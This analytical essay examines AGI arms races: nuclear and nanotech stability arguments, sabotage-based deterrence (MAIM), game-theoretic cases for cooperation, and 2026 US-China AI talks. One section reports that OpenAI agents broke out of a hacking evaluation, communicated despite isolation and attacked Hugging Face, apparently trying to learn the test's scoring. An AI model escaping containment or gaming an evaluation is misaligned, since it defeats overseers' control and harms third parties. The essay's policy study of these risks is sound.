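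Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, summarises a large literature which holds that war is more likely when attackers have the advantage. Aggressors expect to win, and even states that don't want their neighbours' land may attack first because they fear being attacked.

Nuclear weapons might reverse this. The theorists Intriligator and Brito argued that some arms races lead to peace and some disarmament leads to war. Two states with a handful of missiles each might be tempted to strike first, but two with thousands each know that enough would survive a first strike to destroy the attacker. *Arms Races and War Initiation* argues that their model rests on questionable assumptions about when states would launch a nuclear attack and what a nuclear war would be like. Under most of the alternative assumptions the paper tests, arms races are unlikely to bring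 a stable peace. The Cold War passed without a nuclear war, but it is only one case and included several close calls.

This record is a reason to worry about an AGI race, but most of it concerns armies and fleets, which take years to build and which rivals can count. The danger could be greater if AI lets states build weapons much faster.

### Gubrud's two kinds of stability

In a paper written years before most people took AGI seriously, Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, used two tests from Cold War strategy:

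- **Arms-race stability:** an arms race is stable if neither side can gain much by surging ahead. It is unstable if a faster build-up, or a quicker jump to the next generation of weapons, brings a significant advantage.
- **Crisis stability:** a crisis is stable if neither side can gain much by moving first. It is unstable if the first to mobilise, seize ground or attack would have a significant advantage in the fighting that followed.

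An arms race can continue even when crises become more stable. Submarines hidden in the ocean made Cold War crises more stable, because no first strike could destroy them all, but the two sides kept adding warheads.

Gubrud thought that both kinds of stability would fail once states had assemblers, microscopic machines that build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. Nobody has made one. He supposed that an assembler might copy itself in as little as fifteen minutes. If two states have equal technology and one starts its build-up later, the leader's advantage while both are still growing is:

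advantage = 2^(delay / doubling time)

A state that starts fifteen minutes late faces twice as many machines as it has, and one that starts an hour late faces sixteen times as many. Gubrud thought an advantage of only a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack, so neither state could safely wait once it suspected the other had begun.

The build-up would slow when the machines ran short of materials and energy, perhaps within hours. A late starter with equal resources would then catch up. This makes the situation worse, because the leader would have only a short time to use its advantage. A state that knew it had fewer resources would also have a motive to start early and in secret.

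Crisis stability would fail at sea and in space, where the two sides' machines would mingle. An attacker could order all its machines to strike at the same moment. The victim's machines might be programmed to hit back automatically, but a warning cannot travel faster than light, and processing it takes time. As the number of machines grew, opposing machines would be closer together and have less time to respond. A state that built more machines to feel safer would therefore make a surprise attack more tempting.

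Gubrud thought it unlikely that anyone would gain a decisive lead, and he expected nuclear weapons to remain a powerful deterrent until the new technology was very refined. But he thought the fear that a rival might gain such a lead was the most compelling reason to expect a race.

### What follows from AI alone

The most frightening details, such as an arsenal built in a day or oceans filled with tiny weapons, depend on assemblers. But Gubrud says that most of his points also follow from advanced AI, even if assemblers turn out to be impossible.

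His reason is that people, not materials, limited military production during the Cold War. Workers tire, make mistakes, go home at night and sometimes refuse to take part in a senseless war. If AI could replace them in every mine, factory and headquarters, a government could build up its forces or attack without delay or resistance. A fully automated industry could also build more of itself, so it too could grow by doubling.

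Gubrud admits that it would double much more slowly, and the formula shows how much this matters. The doubling times below are illustrations, except for the fifteen minutes, which is Gubrud's figure.

| Doubling time | Advantage from a one-hour head start | Advantage from a one-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| **15 minutes** | 16 to 1 | Materials run out first |
| **1 week** | About even | About 20 to 1 |
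| **1 year** | About even | 1.06 to 1 |

If automated factories take a year to double, a state that notices its rival's build-up a month late is only about 6 percent behind. It has time to check its information, protest and negotiate. So AI alone would destabilize a race to build more weapons much less than assemblers would, unless robots could build factories and power stations far faster than people do.

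Gubrud's argument about the quality of weapons doesn't depend on assemblers. If AI speeds up weapons research, each side may face secret and untested weapons that it doesn't understand, and may lose confidence that its own forces could survive an attack. Gubrud expected this to overwhelm diplomats and intelligence agencies, which need time to agree on what a new weapon means. Crisis stability might also suffer where AI-guided weapons face each other at close range, such as satellites in neighbouring orbits or drones along a border. A surprise attack there could succeed locally without involving either side's nuclear missiles.

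### A first strike by the losing state

James Miller, the economist who argued that more developers mean more risk-taking, thinks the danger could come before anyone has AGI. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he suggests that a state losing the race might launch a nuclear first strike to stop the winner if it valued being first highly enough, even if it expected to lose most of its own population in the retaliation. Miller adds that every state would want a treaty to prevent this, but most might break it because AGI projects are easy to hide.

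What he describes is a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The decision can be put as a simple comparison. Let D be the loss from the rival's lasting dominance and W the loss from nuclear retaliation. A strike makes sense, on the attacker's own terms, only if:

fall in the chance of dominance > W/D

Suppose a government expects a preventive strike to lead to the loss of most of its people, which it considers 60 percent as bad as permanent domination. The strike is then justified only if it cuts the chance of domination by more than 60 percentage points. It prevents domination only if the rival is about to get AGI, the AGI would bring lasting dominance, and the strike would stop the rival from getting it. If the government assigns each condition an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the strike cuts the chance of domination by only about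 51 points (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), which is not enough.

So Miller's argument requires great confidence about several things that would be hard to know. Fearon doubts whether AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence, and a state that expects its missiles to keep protecting it has little reason to start a nuclear war. But leaders don't always reason this carefully, and some may care more about their regime than about their population. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated losing to an adversary as worse than risking nuclear war.

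They also give two examples of people who took preventive attack seriously. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the American government considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but none of those countries had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

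An attack on an AGI project need not be nuclear, or even violent. If hackers could ruin the project at little risk of retaliation, W would be much smaller and an attack much easier to justify. Preventive sabotage is therefore more likely than the war Miller describes, though it could lead to war.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear rivals avoid war because each could destroy the other.

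Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state's rush to superintelligence threatens other states whether it succeeds or fails. If the state controls what it builds, it may dominate its rivals, and if it loses control, everyone may suffer. Rivals therefore have a strong motive to interfere, and Hendrycks and colleagues think interference is fairly easy. If every state knows that its rivals would disable such a project, none has much to gain by starting one.

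They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. Spies read a developer's messages and learn what it is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage a training run, so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centres.
5. The attacker threatens or strikes targets that have nothing to do with AI.

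The model for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment. Sabotage of AI training would be hard to detect, because training results are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong. Burying a huge data centre would give limited protection, since hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that it would also make construction take three to five times as long and could raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars.

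They use this argument against an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Satellites could easily see the compound, a large share of the best researchers would be Chinese nationals, and China would be unlikely to wait quietly for the result. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist between the great powers, not recommending attacks.

The proposal matters for regulation because the threat of sabotage could penalize racing. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start, joint restraint was worth 3 to each state and racing alone was worth 4. If sabotage would cut a lone racer's payoff to 2 and succeeds more than half the time, racing alone is worth less than 3 on average. A state that trusts its rival to hold back should then hold back too. The threat would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt without any authority above the two states.

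Hendrycks and colleagues also expect the threat to make inspections more attractive, because a state that wants to build useful AI without being attacked has a reason to let its rivals see what it is doing. They hope the standoff will be temporary, and that growing wealth and better relations will eventually allow states to develop superintelligence slowly and under joint supervision.

### Detection and red lines

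A state can threaten a project only if it knows the project exists. A data centre that trains a dangerous model may look exactly like one that trains a customer-service model. Nuclear deterrence is simpler in this respect, because a nuclear attack on a city is unmistakable.

Suppose there are 105 large AI projects, five of which are real bids for dominance. Spies recognise four of the five, but also wrongly suspect 10 of the 100 ordinary projects. A state that sabotaged all 14 suspects would attack 10 ordinary projects and still miss a dangerous one. Those errors might be tolerable if the sabotage were mild and secret, but not if it involved missiles.

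Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on AI companies is easy, since a previously unknown flaw in iPhones or in office messaging software may be enough. They also suggest inspections by AI systems that could examine code and report only whether a site was breaking the rules. These inspections would reduce both kinds of mistake, but the authors call the idea speculative.

Even with good information, the states would have to agree on what justifies an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human help. But a company could automate its research gradually. If people do half the work this year, a quarter next year and a tenth the year after, a rival may never see a moment that seems worth a confrontation. It might attack too early, or wait until the project was too far along to stop.

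They answer that states should announce their thresholds in advance and let rivals see enough to tell dangerous projects from everyday services. This would help, but it requires much of the cooperation that deterrence was meant to make unnecessary.

### Escalation

The state under attack also has to judge what the attack means. Gubrud warned in 1997 that secret sabotage devices would blur the line between confrontation and war, because a state that found them might take them as its last warning before its rival disarmed it. Cyberattacks could have the same effect. If American engineers found Chinese code in a data centre that also served the armed forces, they might not know whether China wanted to delay an AI model or prepare for an invasion of Taiwan.

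Hendrycks and colleagues propose that governments make the escalation ladder clear, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a general war. They also want governments to develop better cyberattacks, so that they don't need missiles, and to build data centres far from cities. They think attacks with bombs or missiles are probably unnecessary.

*Against racing to AGI* is more sympathetic to deterrence than to racing, because deterrence slows both sides down. But it points out that covert sabotage could stop working as surveillance and computer security improve. That would leave only the threat of a missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. A government might hesitate to bomb a nuclear power over a training run, and a rival that expected this might carry on.

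*Superintelligence Strategy* replies that states could agree to stay vulnerable, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. That treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences that the treaty banned. Keeping data centres vulnerable would be harder, because companies want to protect their models from thieves whatever governments have agreed. In the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend enough security to stop terrorists but not a superpower, whereas Aschenbrenner wants security that would keep China out.

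Sabotage also only delays a project, because a state whose training run fails can find the fault and start again, with better security and more reason to distrust its rival. MAIM is most convincing as a way to delay a reckless project for months or to push both sides into negotiations, and much less convincing as a substitute for an agreement.

### Is the danger in the waiting or in the race?

In a September 2025 collection from Perry World House and RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments may miscalculate because they don't know what rivals have built or intend to do. She says a faster and more open race could shorten this period and give states a common understanding of the risks. She also thinks AGI itself might help governments predict events and avoid misunderstandings.

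Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that the speed is the problem. He expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and says competition is already making companies careless about safety and security. He warns that a state which believes its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent may feel it has to strike first.

Kreps's argument works only if a faster race shortens the uncertain period by more than it raises the yearly danger of war. If the chance of war were 2 percent a year, the total risk would be about 18 percent over ten years and about 10 percent over five. But if the faster race doubled the yearly chance to 4 percent, the risk over five years would also be about 18 percent. The argument also depends on the danger falling once AGI arrives, whereas Miller and Gubrud expect the temptation to attack to be strongest around that time.

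Openness seems the stronger part of her proposal. The missile gap was a case of dangerous uncertainty, which satellite photographs ended without anyone having to build missiles faster. A race makes openness harder, because each side has more to lose by revealing what it knows.

Karl Mueller asks how a state developing AGI could keep others from attacking it. It could protect and hide its facilities so that an attack would probably fail. It could threaten to retaliate, though this does little to deter untraceable sabotage. Or it could make peace more attractive to its rivals than an attack by offering them benefits such as access to information or a share of the technology.

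Protecting AI projects from attack conflicts with MAIM, which depends on those projects staying vulnerable. Hidden, well-defended facilities might prevent an attack by a rival that was only mildly worried, but they would alarm a rival that already feared being dominated. An offer to share avoids this problem, but it would have to come early, while the leader still had something to fear from refusing to share and the rival still had reason to believe the leader's promises.

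## The argument that shared danger makes rivals cooperate

A government that fears a rival's AGI project might attack the project or offer the rival an agreement that neither will rush to build AGI. Carl Shulman thinks the danger may be great enough for leaders to choose the agreement.

### Shulman's premises

In the 2000s some writers wanted governments to slow research on intelligent machines, so that there would be more time to make them safe. Others replied that competition between countries would defeat any such rule, and some pointed to the failure to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, responded by setting out ways in which intelligent software differs from nuclear weapons. Combined with what Shulman and Armstrong (2011) wrote two years later, his argument runs like this:

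1. AGI threatens every state, because an accident could cause a global catastrophe and a success could give one state military dominance over all the others.
2. Leaders come to understand this while they can still do something about it.
3. They therefore have more to gain from controlling AGI than they had from controlling nuclear weapons.
4. So they may cooperate more than rivals usually do.

The third step depends on how well states have learned to live with nuclear weapons. Deterrence has been fairly stable, nuclear powers protect their allies, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. One more nuclear power is therefore unwelcome but bearable. After Pakistan tested its bombs in 1998, for example, the United States could deter an attack as well as before. But AGI could become dangerous as soon as somebody built a system that could start an intelligence explosion, even if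 nobody meant to use it as a weapon.

The first premise includes two threats, but only fear of an accident gives a state a reason to want nobody to rush, including itself. A state that fears a rival's dominance has a reason to want nobody else to succeed, which it could achieve by winning. Leaders who worry only about dominance could therefore accept everything Aschenbrenner says about the need to race, so Shulman's argument works only if they also worry about accidents.

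### Why control is worth more but harder to achieve

Shulman and Armstrong conclude that states would gain more from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons but would also find it harder to coordinate, and they don't predict that states will cooperate.

One difficulty is that each improvement in AI brings economic and medical benefits much larger than its immediate harms, and voters may not want to give up those benefits to prevent a distant and unfamiliar danger. Shulman and Armstrong think an outright ban would need strong evidence of a very high risk in the near future. They are more hopeful about an agreement to develop AI slowly, with strict precautions, and to share the benefits among all the powers.

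Cheating on an AI agreement is also harder to detect than cheating on a nuclear one, because AI research needs only skilled people and computers, not uranium. Tomasik, citing Shulman's 2009 paper, writes that better government surveillance would make hidden projects less likely.

Even a state that catches another cheating might be too late to punish it. If a country breaks a nuclear treaty, the others can impose sanctions or build more weapons of their own. But a country that secretly started an intelligence explosion might soon be strong enough to ignore such penalties, and if its government expects this, the threat of them can't deter it.

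### How much danger is enough

A worked example shows how the danger of an accident can change the game. Suppose each state values joint restraint at 5, winning a race at 10, losing it at −5 and a disaster at −50. If both race, each wins half the races that avoid disaster. Let r be the chance of disaster when one state races, and q the chance when both do. The expected payoffs are:

racing alone: 10(1 − r) − 50r

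holding back while the rival races: −5(1 − r) − 50r

both racing: 2.5(1 − q) − 50q

The 2.5 is the average of 10 and −5. If r is 5 percent and q is 10 percent, racing alone is worth 9.5 − 2.5, or 7. Holding back while the rival races is worth −4.75 − 2.5, or −7.25. If both race, each gets 2.25 − 5, or −2.75. The same method gives the other rows of the table.

| Risk if one races / both race | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Result |
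|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5% / 10%** | 5 | 7 | −2.75 | −7.25 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **10% / 20%** | 5 | 4 | −8 | −9.5 | Stag hunt |
| **20% / 40%** | 5 | −2 | −18.5 | −14 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |

In the top row, an agreement would need penalties. In the middle row, trust can be enough. If the rival holds back, a state gets 5 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If the rival races, the state gets −9.5 by holding back and −8 by racing. It therefore does better to hold back only if it is more than 60 percent sure that its rival will do the same. In the bottom row, a state should hold back even if its rival races.

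If a second racer always doubles the risk, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when r passes about 8 percent, and restraint becomes the best choice whatever the rival does when r passes 12.5 percent. With these payoffs, a fairly small change in the estimated risk could change a government's whole policy.

The bottom row depends on two assumptions, though. One is that a state makes disaster less likely by holding back. If the risk is instead 40 percent whether one state races or both do, holding back while the rival races is worth −3 − 20, or −23, but joining in is still worth −18.5. A state that thinks its rival will build a dangerous AGI even without competition has a reason to race, however great the danger.

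The other assumption is that losing is much better than a disaster. If defeat means conquest, a government may count it as −50, the same as a disaster. Holding back while the rival races is then worth −50, so the government does better to race as well, which is worth −32 even with a 40 percent risk of disaster. But racing alone is worth only −2, compared with 5 for joint restraint, so both states would want an agreement. Danger makes an agreement attractive in both cases, but a state has reason to hold back without one only if losing would be bearable and its own restraint would make everyone safer.

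### Whose estimate of the danger counts

Governments act on the risk they believe they face. Suppose the American government believes the bottom row of the table and the Chinese government believes the top row. The United States holds back regardless of what China does, and China expects 7 from racing alone, so it races. The United States then ends up with −14 by its own estimate. If only one government becomes alarmed, the less worried one may win the race. Shulman and Armstrong expect the powers with the most optimistic estimates, or the most cavalier attitudes, to be the most likely to take the lead.

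Two governments can race even if both are worried. If both believe the middle row, but each thinks the other believes the top row, each will expect its rival to race and will race too. To avoid this, each government has to know that the other is worried. A secret warning from American scientists to the president would do little to achieve that, but tests that both governments could run and discuss would help more.

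States can also easily fake concern. A state that is behind has an obvious motive to exaggerate the danger, because a slowdown would help it catch up, so a state that is ahead may dismiss even real warnings. A warning is more convincing when the government giving it also slows its own projects.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to show that people who favour racing should, on their own assumptions, want an agreement. They grant that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this, act rationally and care above all about survival. They argue that, on these assumptions, a state would have to get past three dangers to win the race.

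The first is a preventive attack by a rival that fears losing its nuclear deterrent. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing, and there would be no need to hurry. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely at such a scale. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time for safety. Spying by the rival doesn't solve the problem either, because the rival keeps up if it succeeds and has more reason to attack if it fails. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

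The second danger is losing control of the AI. A system that could defeat every other army could also defeat the army of the state that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that the very fast progress needed for a decisive advantage would leave researchers the least time to learn how to control the system.

The third danger is that the few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that their country had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. Winning the race might therefore end the democracy that the United States had raced to defend.

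Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance (about 11 percent) that its rival will too, compared with 60 percent in the earlier example. The threshold is so low because they assume that winning a race, with all its dangers, is worth only a fifth as much as both states holding back.

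This may be reasonable for a government that wants only to survive. Suppose winning in the earlier example is worth 5, no more than joint restraint. Racing alone is then worth only 4.75 − 2.5, or 2.25, even with the lowest risks in the table, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. But a small risk may not deter a government that wants victory for its own sake. The American AI Action Plan describes a race for "global dominance", which sounds like more than a wish to survive, although a slogan is poor evidence of how much risk leaders would accept.

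Katzke and Futerman accept that a rational state may race despite the danger. In one of their examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes there is a 10 percent chance it will lose control of it. If it stops, it believes there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when he considered whether an atomic test might destroy the atmosphere. He said he would rather accept Nazi slavery than run that risk.

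An agreement could change the American choice even if no one shared Compton's view. If it cut China's chance of building superintelligence to 5 percent, stopping would be safer for the United States, so the agreement could be worth having despite the risk that China would cheat.

The argument is strong against Aschenbrenner, who accepts its main assumption, but much weaker against officials who see AI as an ordinary source of wealth and military strength. These officials have less reason to fear a rival's victory, but also little reason to sign a treaty about superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman say a country can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. But a company that keeps improving its products might build superintelligence even if no government decides to race.

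### The Baruch Plan

No historical case directly tests Shulman's argument. Shulman and Armstrong point out that the Manhattan Project scientists thought the risk of igniting the atmosphere was tiny, so the case is weak evidence of whether leaders would give up a decisive advantage to avoid a larger risk. Past agreements on nuclear and biological weapons are the nearest substitute.

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining, and would inspect every country. No great power could use its veto to protect a state that broke the rules. The United States would hand over its bombs only once the system was working.

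The Soviet Union proposed to ban and destroy the bombs first and agree on controls afterwards. It also refused to give up its veto. At the end of the year, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

Both governments had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, but that didn't make the offer attractive to Stalin. He would have had to stop his bomb project and admit inspectors while the Americans kept their bombs and the knowledge to build more. The United States also tested two bombs in the Pacific in July, during the talks. A country that is a few months behind in AGI might likewise see a proposed freeze as a plan to keep it behind.

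Shulman's argument, however, assumes that building a dangerous technology endangers the builder too, and in 1946 building an atomic bomb did not seriously endanger the country that built it. If Stalin had thought that his first test might destroy Moscow, he would have had a much better reason to sign. The failure of the Baruch Plan is therefore only weak evidence against this argument, though it is good evidence that an agreement must offer something to the side that is behind.

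### After the Cuban missile crisis

The best historical evidence for Shulman's argument comes from October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. For thirteen days, both governments thought they might soon fight a nuclear war. President Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. Each leader was frightened and could see that the other was too, which is what a stag hunt requires.

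Agreements soon followed. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, the "hotline", and in August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In 1968 they signed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

The arms race continued after these agreements. Both sides kept testing underground, and the Soviet stockpile grew from a few thousand warheads in 1962 to about 40,000 in 1986. The two sides did not limit the number of long-range missiles until 1972. The crisis mostly led to measures that reduced accidents, misunderstandings and radioactive fallout without much reducing either side's military strength. Some of these measures might have been agreed without the crisis, since talks on a test ban had begun in 1958.

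### The biological weapons treaty

Biological weapons are a closer comparison to AGI than nuclear weapons are because, like AGI, they can escape and kill the people who made them. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. He gave up little, since a country with nuclear weapons did not have much use for biological ones.

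The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat and continued the programme. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

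This is the hardest of the three cases for Shulman's argument. The shared danger was enough to make the Soviet government sign the Biological Weapons Convention, but not to make it comply, even after a deadly accident in one of its own cities. Leaders might take the risk of an AGI disaster more seriously, because it could kill everyone rather than dozens. But the Soviet Union cheated for about twenty years, and the West survived because biological weapons didn't bring dominance. If Shulman and Armstrong are right about an intelligence explosion, other states might not survive even one year of cheating on AGI.

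### Whether the warning would come in time

Leaders also have to see the danger early enough. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt worry that governments may not regulate AGI until an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that makes the possibility of AGI obvious to everyone. By then AGI might be close, and arms control treaties take a long time to negotiate.

The record partly supports this. The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty came five years after the first talks. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons alone in 1968, and the treaty took effect in 1975. If AGI arrived two years after a Sputnik-like shock, agreements that slow would come too late.

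But governments can move faster when they have done the preparation or when the commitment is small. The final negotiations on the test ban took only ten days, because diplomats and scientists had already spent years on the details. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments took only until September to adopt a convention requiring states to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. Goertzel and Pitt's worry is therefore a good reason to draft agreements before governments are ready to sign them.

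The Sputnik example has a second problem, which is that the United States responded to the real Sputnik by speeding up. A breakthrough can make victory look more valuable without making the race look more dangerous. In the middle row of the table, if the value of winning rises from 10 to 20, the payoff from racing alone becomes 13 and the stag hunt turns back into a prisoner's dilemma.

A frightening accident might be a more useful warning than a breakthrough. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research organisation in Washington, predicts that military AI will repeatedly make deadly mistakes "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider." He may be right about the politics, but waiting for a catastrophe is a poor plan when the first one could be too severe to recover from. An accident would be most useful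 if it were serious enough to frighten governments but small enough to leave them time to act.

### The Hugging Face breach

Something close to this happened in July 2026. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

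METR, which evaluates AI models, published an investigation in August that found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring system worked.

The breach gave governments public evidence that a leading company could lose control of its agents, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in the following weeks. But it also showed what such agents could do to an enemy. An official who read METR's report might reasonably have become both more worried about accidents and more eager to have agents better than China's.

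### What the United States and China agreed

In September the Chinese and US governments held talks on AI in the United States. China's commerce ministry called them the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' regular trade consultations, as quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). President Xi Jinping then visited Washington.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" between the two countries on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November. The two countries would also open a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War hotline. The White House did not make clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

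The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The Express Tribune reported that China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, although Beijing said it valued Washington's use of "super intelligence". The Trump administration uses that term for AI in general, so it doesn't mean that the two governments are negotiating over machines far more capable than people.

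On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems and that nobody should have illusions about their differences.

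Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Bessent said they agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, and mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The idea wasn't entirely new, since President Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

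TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The governments would have to decide, for example, which operations are "major". Depending on that definition, a commander might approve a whole campaign once and leave each strike to a machine, or might have to approve every strike.

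On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

The two countries kept competing throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

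Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. American officials discussed safety controls with six AI companies on 3 December, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) describes these talks as part of a domestic accord, not an agreement with China.

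Neither government has published any limit on how fast it may develop AI or how powerful its models may become. The agreements are like the hotline of 1963, which made a misunderstanding less likely but didn't reduce either side's weapons. They would do little to help in a prisoner's dilemma, but they could help in a stag hunt. If the two countries do exchange test methods and report accidents, they may reach similar estimates of the danger, and each will learn what the other believes.

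### Whether alarm brought the two sides together

The September agreements came after the July breach, but the breach probably did not prompt the plan for the September talks. News of the plan came out on 21 July, only a day after OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack. Trump and Xi had also already discussed AI regulation at their summit in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Later that month, Fudan University (2026) described the summit as having brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two countries.

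More general alarm may have played a part, since the talks, according to the same report of 21 July, would cover the risks of increasingly powerful models as well as the tensions caused by competition. The breach may also have influenced what the two sides agreed, because a channel for reporting incidents is an obvious response to a serious one. But nobody involved has publicly given this as the reason, and governments have set up such channels after many kinds of crisis.

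Chinese state media and commentators instead claimed that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in July (Asia Times, 2026). They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the explanation isn't absurd, because a leading country that expects its advantage to shrink has a reason to negotiate while it still has something to offer.

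Trump's change of tone in the autumn is better evidence that alarm matters. In September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A growing number of technology failures in the United States then led him to replace the White House's cyber director. In November he announced joint guardrails and said the technology might be too powerful.

There are other explanations for this. Voters from both parties had opposed unlimited growth in data centres at the midterm elections, and Trump had few other results to show from his trip. He also called the technology "almost completely good" and continued to oppose international regulation. If he had come to believe the risk was as high as in the middle row of the table, he should have been ready to limit American development in return for Chinese limits, but he has not publicly offered to do so.

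## The argument that automation makes states self-reliant and cooperation harder

The United States and China discussed AI in September 2026 at trade consultations, which exist because each country buys a great deal from the other. Mark Gubrud's argument implies that AI could weaken this reason for rivals to talk. If machines make a state self-reliant, able to meet its economic and military needs without other states, it loses less when its relations with them worsen.

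### What Gubrud argued

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud wrote mostly about molecular assemblers, but he expected advanced AI to disrupt the world economy even more. His argument runs like this:

1. Countries make what they need at home from local materials, and this gradually replaces international trade in both raw materials and finished goods.
2. As trade declines, states lose "a powerful source of common interest in a stable world order".
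3. Many people lose their work, and economic insecurity may bring demagogues to power.
4. The new machines make it possible to mine and build in the oceans, Antarctica and space, so states have more territory to quarrel over just as they have less to lose by quarrelling.
5. Machines also replace the workers and soldiers whose tiredness and refusal used to slow arms races.

Gubrud thought the fourth step was the most likely to turn even friendly democracies against each other. He didn't consider any of this certain. He thought a golden age of plenty was possible, but wrote that "we don't know how to organize one."

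The first step is much more plausible with assemblers than with AI alone. Assemblers would work mostly with light, common elements, which nearly every country has. An AI can design a motor and run the factory that makes it, but the factory still needs copper.

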